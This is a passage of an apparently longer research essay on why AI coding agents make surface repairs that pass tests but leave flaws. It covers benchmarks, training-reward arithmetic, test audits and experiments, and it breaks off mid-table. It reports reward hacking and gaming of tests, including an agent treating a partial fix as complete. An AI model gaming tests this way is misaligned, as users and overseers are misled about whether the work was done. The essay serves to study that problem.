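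The best of nine models, GLM-5.3, passed 28.33 percent of the tasks. Partial progress was much more common. The programs averaged 44.5 out of 100 on the hidden tests before any repair and between 50.87 and 76.43 afterwards, depending on the model and set-up. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, though GLM-5.3 completed more repairs.

The researchers sorted 253 failed attempts by their main cause:

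| Main cause of failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protected some functions or routes and left others open | 96 | 37.9% |
| Misjudged the cause or the place to fix | 58 | 22.9% |
| Missed a rule of the application, such as who may do what | 52 | 20.6% |
| Broke something that had worked | 24 | 9.5% |
| Other or unclear | 23 | 9.1% |

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook a partial fix for a complete one. A program was supposed to refuse any request that reused a one-time code. The agent repaired several other checks, then tested its work by sending the same request twice. The program refused the second request, but only because it carried an outdated version number. The check on one-time codes still didn't work. When the researchers' test sent a used code with a current version number, the program accepted the request.

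Luo and colleagues also generated matched versions of 30 tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each one five times. Adding flaws and routes lowered the pass rate by 13.3 percentage points, while enlarging the codebase lowered it by 8.0. The number of things to protect may therefore matter at least as much as the amount of code to read. But the margins of error overlap, and a task with more flaws also gives an agent more ways to fail.

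We should be cautious about comparing these failures with those in FLAWED. The programs are synthetic, and an agent that left a route open may never have found the flaw behind it, whereas 1Password told the models which flaw to fix.

A security expert judged 8 of 100 patches that passed SecProbe's tests to be incomplete. Yu and colleagues found a much higher rate, 40 percent, after checking patches against a single attack and the existing tests. The difference is consistent with broader checks catching more surface repairs, but the two studies used different tasks, systems and standards.

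### How often people's fixes fall short

Human programmers also block the demonstrated attack but leave the underlying flaw. Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reviewed the 18 "zero-days" (flaws that attackers exploit before the developers have a fix) from the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of these were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021.

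In two of the cases, one in Windows and one in Chromium (the software underlying Chrome), the earlier patch blocked the route that the proof of concept took but did not fix the cause. Attackers then reached the same flaw another way. In a third case, on Apple's iOS, the patch set an upper limit on a size but no lower limit.

Two of the nine flaws had received a fix that later stopped working, so not all nine were incomplete repairs. Stone describes one of them, a flaw in the browser engine WebKit that was completely patched in 2013, before a change in 2016 undid the repair. A regression test might have caught that change.

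The share of exploited zero-days that are variants of earlier vulnerabilities varies from year to year. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) puts it at 25 percent for 2020, and The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* puts it at over 40 percent of 41 zero-days for the whole of 2022. These figures don't measure how often people write incomplete patches, because they cover only exploited flaws and leave out sound patches that nobody gets past. Attackers also have good reason to revisit a flaw they already understand, which could raise the share.

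We have to look at ordinary bugs to find a rate per fix. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied repairs to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, 39 percent were wrong. These figures include both unfinished repairs and repairs that introduced new errors. The software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), estimates that about 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, and over 20 percent do in very complex, poorly structured programs.

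Follow-up fixes suggest a similar pattern. In Mozilla and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment, 22 to 33 percent of bugs have more than one recorded change. Some of those changes were probably planned in stages, but many repaired what the first attempt had missed. The later changes seldom repeat the first one in duplicate code. About two thirds of the newly edited files are directly linked to the code fixed first, for example by a function call. In the invoice example, these files are more like the nightly export than the refund routine, so searching for copies of the mistake would not be enough.

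### What the comparison shows about training

The gap between the human 15 to 24 percent and the models' 54 percent doesn't show that models are much worse. Yin and colleagues sampled fixes that developers had released, presumably after some review, while 1Password chose six difficult flaws and graded first drafts. Nobody gave the six flaws to human programmers under the same conditions. The only human fix we can compare with the models' work, the first Linux patch, contained the same error as about a third of theirs. METR's maintainer study had the same reviewers judge human and agent patches, but it wasn't about security.

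People, like the early repair tools, leave repairs incomplete without any reinforcement learning, but incentives may still matter. Programmers are also judged on visible results, because a manager can more easily see that an attack has stopped working than that every route is closed. Stone says companies may need to change their incentive structures, staffing and testing, and notes that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively. If people leave repairs unfinished partly because they are rewarded for closing cases, training rewards could have a similar effect on models.

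Unfamiliarity with the code is another possible cause that people and agents share. Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes. The paper's abstract doesn't give their share of the correct fixes, so we can't tell from it how much unfamiliarity raised the risk. An agent working in a codebase for the first time is in much the same position as those developers.

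Models may also have learned the habit from people. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model trains on public text and code, including developers' bug fixes. If a sizeable share of those fixes were incomplete, a model that learned to write typical fixes would learn to write incomplete ones too. Project histories could make this worse, because when a developer finishes a repair months later, the second change is recorded separately and the first still looks like a complete fix for the reported bug.

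Yu and colleagues come closest to this argument. They suggest, but didn't test, that models' knowledge of well-studied types of flaw may bias them toward fixing symptoms. Their PHP example fits this explanation, because a check just before the crash is a standard defensive measure that could come from many programs.

The shared Linux error is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainers' first fix restored an earlier version of the code, so the models could have remembered that version from training. They could also have made the same mistake independently, because the mistake is easy to make in that code.

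Imitation of people may not fully explain why agents make incomplete fixes. Public code includes follow-up fixes as well as first attempts, and models have presumably read plenty of advice like Stone's, which is to find the root cause of a flaw, search for similar flaws elsewhere, and compare the proposed patch with the cause before releasing it. A model could have learned that procedure from people just as easily as the shortcut of patching only the visible flaw.

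Researchers could test directly whether models learn incomplete fixes from people by training one copy of a model on bug reports paired with developers' first fixes, and another on the same reports paired with everything the developers eventually changed. If the second copy's repairs left fewer ways to exploit new flaws, the training examples would be at least partly responsible for incomplete fixes. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen or weaken the model's initial habit, depending on which repairs earned a reward.

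## How a reward from tests treats a partial repair

A pass-or-fail test reward gives a surface repair the same score as a complete one whenever both get the same test result. Equal scores alone give the agent no reason to prefer surface repairs, but training can end up favoring them if the agent already makes them more often or if complete repairs take more work.

### Eight attempts at the invoice

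Many recipes for training on test results, including the one Song and colleagues used, are versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The reward is again 1 if a patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. All the attempts at the same task form a group, and the update scores each attempt by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward.

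Suppose an agent attempts the invoice repair eight times, and the only test checks that invoice 1042 comes to $53.95. Two attempts are complete repairs, which also deal with the refund routine, the export, the stored totals and the documentation. Four apply only the one-line patch, and two fail the test. Six attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.75.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
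|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete repair | 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Surface repair | 4 | 1 | +0.25 | +1.0 |
| Failure | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The original version of the method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which gives +0.58 for a pass and −1.73 for a failure. Song and colleagues skip that division and compare each attempt's reward with the average of the others, which gives +0.29 and −0.86. Both formulas give complete and surface repairs the same advantage, because the two kinds of repair receive the same reward.

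Even when surface and complete repairs get equal advantages, training can change how often the agent makes each. A very simple model (a softmax policy) illustrates this. It holds one number for each of the three outcomes and picks an outcome with probability proportional to e raised to that number. A training step adds to each number the total advantage of that outcome, multiplied by a learning rate. If the model starts with the proportions in the table and the learning rate is 0.1, failures fall from 25 to 20.9 percent. Surface repairs rise from 50 to 53.6 percent, but complete repairs rise only from 25 to 25.5 percent, because there were more surface repairs to reward.

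*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this for GRPO. If two answers both pass, the odds of the more common one are expected to rise, and they rise faster as its lead grows. In a simulation that started with three equally likely correct answers, one came to dominate, and which one depended on chance in the early samples.

A pass-or-fail reward tends to strengthen whichever kind of passing repair the model already makes most often, including surface repairs it learned from people's incomplete fixes. If the agent had started with four complete repairs and two surface repairs, the same arithmetic would have favored the complete ones.

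The effect also depends on some attempts failing. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group in which most attempts get the same score contributes almost nothing to training, however many of those attempts were wrong. Once the agent always passes the test on invoice 1042, it learns nothing more from the task, even if every patch leaves the refund routine broken. Song and colleagues excluded as trivial any tasks that the models generating their training examples always solved, but a model can pass the tests every time without completing the repair.

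Real language models are more complicated than three numbers. The complete repair and the one-line patch share their most important steps, finding the function and correcting the rounding, so rewarding either one makes those steps more likely in both. The effect on the steps that only the complete repair needs is harder to predict. Lochab and colleagues report that GRPO raised models' first-try accuracy on mathematics problems but reduced the number they could solve in many tries, which is consistent with training narrowing the range of solutions they try. However, those models were small, and mathematics problems have no counterpart to the refund routine that a partial repair can miss.

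### When a complete repair costs more

So far, a complete repair has been as easy as a surface repair. In practice it usually takes more steps and changes more code. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding about any real agent. It uses three quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the extra work makes a complete repair fail, because it breaks a test or uses up the budget.
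- *c* is the penalty for extra effort, on a scale where passing the tests is worth 1.
- *d* is the probability that the tests catch a surface repair.

On average, a complete repair earns 1 − *q* − *c* and a surface repair earns 1 − *d*. The complete repair earns more only if *d* is greater than *q* + *c*. Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one earns more.

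| Situation | *d* | *q* | *c* | Complete repair earns | Surface repair earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only test checks invoice 1042 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Hidden tests catch three surface repairs in ten | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| The same tests, with a larger codebase and a tight budget | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If a complete repair takes little extra work, the tests don't have to be very good to favor it. In the second row, they would favor complete repairs even if they caught only 7 surface repairs in 100. But if the tests catch nothing, as in the first row, the reward favors the surface repair whenever the complete one takes any extra work. In the third row, the same tests can favor either kind of repair, depending on how much room the agent has to work.

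Both disadvantages also occur in real training. Song and colleagues found that 24.3 percent of the attempts cut off by a limit had solved the issue. These attempts originally earned nothing, and the half credit that Song and colleagues introduced is still less than a success within the limit earns. Some versions of GRPO also favor short successes without an explicit penalty. The original formula averages an attempt's update over its length, so each step of a short successful attempt is reinforced more strongly than each step of a long one. Song and colleagues removed this bias by dividing by a constant instead of the attempt's length.

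The condition assumes that every attempt is either a complete repair or a surface repair, and that a surface repair fails only if the tests catch what it left out. It also assumes that the agent can make both kinds but can't predict which consequences the tests will check, so it has to adopt one policy for all of them.

That last assumption may be the least realistic. Hidden tests might catch a faulty refund routine fairly often but never check the documentation, and a test that creates its own invoices can't reveal wrong totals from last year. If the agent's habits can differ from one consequence to another, the condition applies to each consequence separately. Training would then favor repairing the refund routine and skipping the documentation, even if the tests are good overall.

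Even when complete repairs earn a higher average reward, training may not favor them over surface repairs right away. For example, a group of eight attempts might contain one complete repair that passes, four surface repairs, one of which the tests catch, and three outright failures. Half of the attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The complete repair gets +0.5 in total and the surface repairs get +1.0, so in the simple softmax model surface repairs still become more common relative to complete ones, even though they pass less reliably. This changes once outright failures become rare, because the two kinds of repair are then compared mainly with each other.

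By that time the agent may rarely make a complete repair. If it does so in 1 percent of attempts, a group of eight has only about an 8 percent chance of containing one. If someone then improved the tests to catch every surface repair, all eight attempts would fail in most groups. The advantages in those groups would all be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Better tests can reinforce complete repairs only if the agent already makes some.

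### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in workers' pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who finds effort burdensome and divides it among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of the tasks but sees only imperfect measures of the work, and some tasks may have no measure. In the simplest contract, pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on the measures.

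For much of the analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost depends only on the worker's total effort and not on how the worker divides it. A larger bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others. For the invoice repair, let *t*₁ be the effort spent on passing the test and *t*₂ the effort spent on everything else. The worker tries to maximize

bonus(*t*₁) + fixed pay − cost(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

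Effort on the other consequences, *t*₂, affects the worker's cost but not their pay, so once extra work becomes a burden, the worker has no financial reason to spend any of it on those consequences.

Their main example is the debate over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may sacrifice quality for quantity or take poor care of their machines.

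Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the bonus for a measured task should be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure, and that a fixed wage with no bonus is sometimes best. GRPO has no direct equivalent of a fixed wage, since a constant reward makes every advantage zero. The closest equivalent would be to leave poorly tested tasks out of training, so that they at least don't reinforce bad habits.

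They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could try something similar by having one agent write the patch and another look for unhandled consequences. The second agent would still need its own score, so the measurement problem would remain, but work on the patch would no longer compete with work on the consequences.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems, and argues that the structure of their performance measure is unusually transparent. The analogy is imperfect because the theory describes a worker who understands the contract and weighs pay against effort. A language model need not do either, since training changes its behavior directly. The theory also assumes that tasks compete for effort. They do when an agent has few steps left, but when it has many, the same search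 of the code might help with both the test and the refund routine.

### Selection without a motive

Early repair tools such as GenProg produced surface repairs without weighing effort against reward or learning from one bug to the next.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. Of 414 patches reported for GenProg, only 110 produced the right output on the tests, and only 5 were correct. Many of the patches that didn't produce the right output had passed because the test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

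The researchers found that 104 of the 110 patches that actually passed were equivalent to deleting functionality. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature or part of it made the test pass. In one case, a safety check in the image library libtiff rejected input that it should have accepted. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. The SymPy patch that disabled a check on imaginary coordinates followed the same pattern.

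Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. On the same 105 defects, Kali found test-passing patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg, so GenProg's more elaborate search was adding very little.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used separate tests to measure what such patches miss. The researchers collected faulty student-written versions of six short C programs assigned in a class. Two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, tried to make 778 of these versions pass the instructor's tests, and the researchers checked the results with a second set of tests that the tools had not been given. The median patch from each tool passed all of the first set but only 75 percent of the second. Software researchers call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for when a model fits its training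 data but does badly on new data. If a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, both tools were more likely to break something else than to improve the program.

These results show that selecting patches by tests is enough to produce surface repairs. If many possible patches pass and most of those are wrong, a process that accepts any passing patch will usually accept a wrong one, even without a learned habit or a wish to deceive. A modern agent that stops when its tests pass makes the same kind of selection while it works, so a surface repair is weak evidence about what its training taught it.

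The same kind of selection happens during training, often in more than one stage. Before reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues had other models attempt the tasks, discarded every attempt that failed the tests, and trained their model to imitate a selection of the rest. A surface repair that passed could become an example for the model to copy. Training has a lasting effect that GenProg's search did not, because the model may keep making the same kind of repair in jobs that have no tests.

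Stronger tests didn't help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran the tool again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found none. For most of the defects, the correct patch probably wasn't among the edits GenProg could make. Its search also had little to guide it, because most of the programs failed just one test, and an attempt either passed that test or made no measurable progress. An agent whose eight attempts all fail has similarly little to guide it.

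### How hidden tests can teach thoroughness

Test rewards can also encourage complete repairs, because finding the root cause is often the easiest way to pass tests that the agent can't see. If hidden tests check twenty different invoices, correcting the rounding is much simpler than guessing the twenty amounts. If hidden tests sometimes cover refunds too, it helps to search the code for other places that truncate amounts. An agent trained on thousands of tasks can learn habits that work for most hidden tests, even though it can't learn what each one will check.

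The students in the study by Smith and colleagues were in a similar situation. The grading system showed them how many tests their program had passed but not what the tests were, so when a submission failed, they had to go back and think about the requirements. That didn't fully protect their fixes from overfitting, and the tools did no worse than the students.

Better tests did help the tools in that study. The researchers gave them 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the instructor's tests, and the patches did better on unseen tests as the share rose. Patches based on the instructor's tests, which came from the written requirements, also did much better on unseen tests than patches based on tests generated automatically from a model solution. The repaired programs were about 13 to 24 lines long, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to large projects.

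Modern agents also start from a much better position than GenProg. Most of the random edits that passed GenProg's tests were deletions, whereas language models are trained on repairs that people wrote. In the studies of SWE-bench Verified, most of the agents' passing patches appeared to be correct. The same seems to be true in training, where *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of passing patches were wrong. If correct patches are already more common, the drift toward common answers should favor them.

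But those studies provide little evidence about copies of a fault elsewhere or wrong records in a database. Nobody has shown that, in these cases, agents start out making complete repairs more often than partial ones.

Song and colleagues offer some evidence that test rewards can make an agent work harder, which counts against the idea that training always favors the least effort. During reinforcement learning, their agent gradually took more steps per task while its reward rose. They suggest, plausibly, that it was exploring the code more fully and checking its own work more carefully. However, they judged the results with the same kind of test that supplied the reward, so the extra steps could have gone entirely into passing tests.

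Hidden tests can reward thoroughness only in things they sometimes check. *The Verification Horizon* describes unit tests, which check small parts of a program, as a fairly reliable signal that takes few resources to produce but covers "only a thin layer of intent." In the invoice example, tests could reward the agent for fixing the refund routine and the export, but probably not for correcting the documentation or telling someone about last year's totals.

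An agent might still do these things if it had learned a general habit of checking what else depends on the code it changes. A search for other uses of the rounding rule could turn up the documentation along with the refund routine. But the agent might instead learn to search only for code that a test could run. The reward would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which habit training produces.

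## Training experiments that change what the tests catch

Researchers can study how tests shape an agent's habits by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and giving one copy stricter tests. If that copy makes better repairs, the weaker tests were part of the problem. Three studies from 2026 made this comparison. One found a clear gain from stricter tests, and the other two detected no difference. None directly measured whether the agents' repairs became more complete.

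### How researchers audit training tests

People who build training sets normally check only that each task's tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. This shows that an agent can earn the reward by solving the problem, but it doesn't rule out other ways to earn it. Researchers call a wrong patch that the tests accept a false positive, and a correct patch that the tests reject a false negative.

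One way to look for false positives is to write wrong patches on purpose. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arctic-SWE* for 17,861 tasks from three public collections. A language model wrote patches that a competent programmer might submit after reading only the issue. Some patches fixed the reported case but not the general one. The model then scored each patch with the same program that computes the reward in training.

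On 5,351 of the tasks (30.0 percent), a wrong patch earned the full reward. In a task from the image library Pillow, a function for inverting images crashed on black-and-white ones. The only test that decided the reward called the function and ignored what it returned, so a patch that handed back the image unchanged passed. Another 3,143 tasks (17.6 percent) had tests that rejected a correct patch that differed from the reference. A model decided which patches were wrong, so some of these verdicts may be mistaken. It may also have missed some weak tests by failing to find a wrong patch that passes them.

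Other audits, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, start from patches that agents produced. They had a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set, and collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged each patch without seeing the tests or the reference patch. A passing patch counted as a false positive only if both models called it wrong and a short script, known as a counterexample, confirmed the error. By this rule, 26.1 percent were false positives, and another 37.3 percent remained undetermined. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the false positives by hand. One agreed that 10 of the patches were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

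Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked at successful attempts that developers had published as training examples. Rajan ran 873 patches from a collection called SWE-smith and compared them with the reference patches, and 19.4 percent gave a different result on a case that the issue describes. A language model judged just over half of those differences harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting, and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. One of them loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. In a newer collection, Open-SWE-Traces, seven of the nine wrong fixes were incomplete or broke something else. No person checked these labels.

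| Audit | What it examined | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 17,861 tasks, using deliberately wrong patches | 30.0% of tasks accept one |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 passing patches from SWE-Gym tasks | 26.1% of patches |
| Rajan | 873 training examples from SWE-smith | 6.9% of patches |
| Rajan | 485 training examples from R2E-Gym | 5.4% of patches |
| Rajan | 384 training examples from Open-SWE-Traces | 2.3% of patches |

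The first figure is the share of tasks on which a wrong patch can pass, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent in training would submit one. It also depends on which model writes the wrong patches. Rajan found that, on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 could write a wrong patch that passed the tests for 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could do so for 57.8 percent. The other rates differ partly because the two studies define errors differently. Zhang and colleagues count anything that worked before and no longer does, whereas Rajan counts only errors on cases that the issue describes.

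### A gain from stronger tests

Liu and colleagues next had a model strengthen the tests for the 5,351 tasks. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the program's established public behavior, and the revised tests had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. This worked for 4,909 tasks, and they used 4,889 of those in the experiment.

One task concerns doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code examples in documentation. The requested change is to let the tool accept whole directories. One wrong patch passed the original tests even though it searched each directory only for the default file types, .md and .rst, and ignored any others the user had configured. The new tests include a file with a custom ending, so this patch fails them.

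The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on identical tasks. The only difference was that the original tests decided the reward for one copy and the strengthened tests decided it for the other. To compare them, the researchers had each copy attempt 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified four times and graded the attempts with that benchmark's ordinary tests.

The copy trained with stronger tests solved more problems at every training step where the two were compared. At step 200 it solved 59.1 percent of the problems, while the other copy's best score through step 350 was 55.5 percent. The model had solved 47.4 percent before training.

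The 3.6-point gap is fairly large for a change in the tests alone. Each version was run only once, so some of the gap could be chance, but elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as normal variation between runs.

It is less clear why the stronger tests helped. The obvious explanation is that the original tests rewarded wrong patches and taught the agent to write more of them. The stronger tests may also have helped by keeping more tasks in training, because the researchers dropped a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, the copy trained with the original tests had finished with 40.9 percent of its tasks, compared with 29.0 percent for the copy trained with the stronger tests. Some of the passes on the original tests were probably false, so the agent stopped practicing on problems it hadn't solved. The gain may therefore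 come partly from longer practice on useful tasks.

The researchers also didn't confirm that each new set of tests rejects the wrong patch that the old set had accepted. They added this check later and have run it on only 20 tasks. Rajan's results suggest that the check matters. In one of Rajan's trials, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches failed on the reference patch. Among the tests that passed on the reference patch and that a model then judged effective, Rajan could verify 42, and 16 of those also accepted the wrong patch. If many of the strengthened tests in *Arctic-SWE* have the same weakness, the experiment may understate what good tests can do.

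### Two experiments that found no gain

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a smaller scale. They took 512 tasks from SWE-Gym whose tests they had already audited for false negatives, then made a second version of the set with extra tests by turning their counterexamples into 493 new checks on 143 of the tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each version three times, using different random seeds (numbers that control the randomness in a run).

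| Benchmark | Before training | Without the extra tests | With the extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 problems from SWE-bench Verified | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.8% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The 1.1-point difference on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, comes from a single pair of runs, in which the copy with extra tests led by 5.1 points. That copy was behind by 1.8 points in another pair and level in the third. On SWE-bench Verified, the two copies never differed by more than about a point.

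The benchmark scores might not show a real change in behavior, so the researchers also looked at the training tasks. On the 143 tasks with extra tests, the agent's reward was about 13 points lower than without those tests. Stricter tests reject more patches, so the reward would have been lower even if the agent had learned nothing from them. To separate the effect of stricter grading from that of learning, the researchers applied the extra tests to patches from the agent trained without them, and its reward fell by about as much. Averaged over training, the agent trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 points more often in one pair of runs and 1.8 points more often in another, so it had barely learned to avoid the errors they catch.

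In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the same idea on short Python exercises. Zhang trained small models on 250 exercises with either the original tests, about three per exercise, or a larger set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang used five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance. On new exercises, models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the upper statistical bound on the difference was 0.75 points. Two other model families gave similar results.

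Unlike the two larger studies, this one graded the trained models with the larger set of tests, so it had a fair chance of showing whether training on the weak tests had led them to ignore unusual inputs. But each exercise required only one short function, with no other code, such as a refund routine or nightly export, that a model could overlook when making a repair.

### Why the results may differ

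The two experiments on full codebases differ in so many ways that we can't pick out one cause.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Tasks in each set | 4,889 | 512 |
| Tasks with stronger tests | All | 143 |
| What the new tests target | Shortcuts and partial fixes | Regressions |
| Length of training | At least 350 steps | 80 steps |
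| Runs of each version | One | Three |

The number of strengthened tasks is probably the most important difference. In the SWE-Gym study, 72 percent of the tasks kept their old tests, so most of the agent's rewards still came from those tests. In a sample of 87 false positives from training, the new tests caught a quarter. About half were on tasks that had no new tests, and the rest passed the new tests.

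The researchers may also have left out some of the tasks where the reward misleads an agent most often. They kept a new test only if it accepted at least one correct patch besides the reference, to make sure it didn't just require the developers' own solution. For most of the 81 tasks that had known false positives but got no new tests, every passing patch except the reference was wrong, so the researchers had no second correct patch to check a new test against.

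Training length could matter too. The SWE-Gym agents trained for 80 steps and saw each task two or three times, while the main *Arctic-SWE* result comes from step 200. The smaller model in *Arctic-SWE* also started from a lower score, so it may have had more room to improve.

Chance is another possible explanation for the *Arctic-SWE* result. A single pair of runs can be misleading, and on SWE-bench Pro one pair alone would have suggested a 5-point gain from the extra tests. But on SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues found much less variation between pairs, and a 3.6-point gap would have stood out. This makes chance less convincing, although the two studies used different models and training methods.

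### What the experiments leave out

Zhang and colleagues count a patch as wrong only if a counterexample shows a regression. The script has to produce the same result on the original code and with the reference patch, and a different result with the agent's patch. In the invoice example, this rule catches one of the one-line patch's omissions and misses another. Suppose that the reference patch is a complete repair:

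| | Original code | Reference patch | One-line patch | False positive under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for invoice 1042 | $53.94 | $53.95 | $53.94 | No |
| Nightly export | $53.95 | $53.95 | $53.96 | Yes |

The refund was wrong in the original code, and the one-line patch leaves it wrong. The original code and the reference patch give different results, so no script about refunds can serve as a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses incomplete fixes. Both judging models labeled another 172 patches wrong, but no counterexample confirmed those judgments, and some of these patches may be incomplete fixes.

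The extra tests came from these counterexamples, so training on them could teach an agent to avoid breaking the export but not to repair the refund routine. We therefore learn little from the experiment about surface repairs of the second kind. Rajan's stricter count wouldn't catch the faulty refund routine either, because the customer's report describes an invoice.

*Arctic-SWE* comes closer to the question, because its deliberately wrong patches include partial fixes. But Liu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, measured the result with the ordinary SWE-bench Verified tests, which accept many incomplete patches. An agent that had learned to look for the same fault elsewhere would score higher only where the tests happened to cover one of those other places. An agent could also gain 3.6 points just by getting better at fixing the visible part of the problem. So neither the gain in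 one study nor the lack of one in the other measures completeness.

### Tests that ask for more than the issue does

Removing false negatives seems to have helped more than adding tests did. Zhang and colleagues also compared their audited set with an equally large sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks. Agents trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. *The Verification Horizon* similarly reports that, after tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests were removed, its agent improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified. In both cases the tasks changed as well as the tests, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

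Auditors have to decide how far a fix should reach, and their decision affects what training can teach. About half of the false negatives in the SWE-Gym audit involved behavior that wasn't requested in the issue. In one task, from a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue was a request to split long results into pages in one listing function, but a hidden test also checked for this change in a second function. Of 40 training attempts, 30 made the requested change and received no reward. The only attempt that received a reward had changed both functions.

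The researchers removed this task as flawed, which seems fair because nothing in the issue pointed to the second function. But a test like this also rewards an agent for looking beyond the issue. If a training set tests only what each issue states, agents have little reason to search for the same problem elsewhere.

A case from the medical imaging library MONAI is harder to decide. The issue described a conversion function that added an unwanted dimension to certain arrays, and it named the cause. The hidden test also used a whole number, which the function handled wrongly for the same reason. One auditing model classified the whole number as outside the issue. The other classified it as part of the issue, on the grounds that a fix that leaves whole numbers wrong hasn't dealt with the named cause. The researchers tried to repair the task by adding to its description, but eventually removed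 the task. Under the definition used here, the reasoning for the second classification is stronger, since this is the reported fault with a different input.

### Giving more weight to the harder tests

All of these experiments used a pass-or-fail reward, which gives no credit for partial success. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the existing tests and changed how the reward adds up their results.

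The simplest alternative is to reward a patch for the share of tests it passes. This is seriously flawed because most of the tests check things that already work. In one experiment, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress, and patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged received 58.3 percent of the positive training signals. The agent's performance soon collapsed. This reward seems to encourage agents to change as little as possible rather than make complete repairs.

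*CodeLift* weights the tests by difficulty instead. It groups tests that pass and fail on the same patches, and counts patches with the same test results as one kind. For each group of tests *g*, it calculates *d*(*g*), the share of patch kinds that fail those tests. The group's weight is *d*(*g*) divided by the sum of these shares over all groups. Tests that fewer kinds of patch pass therefore get more weight, and tests that every patch passes get none.

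Imagine that the billing software has hidden tests for the invoice, the refund and the export, plus 20 tests that every patch passes. None of the agent's attempts is a complete repair, and they fall into three kinds:

| Attempt | Invoice | Refund | Export | Pass-or-fail reward | Share of tests passed | *CodeLift* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Fails | Fails | Passes | 0 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
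| One-line patch | Passes | Fails | Fails | 0 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Repairs the invoice and the refund | Passes | Passes | Fails | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

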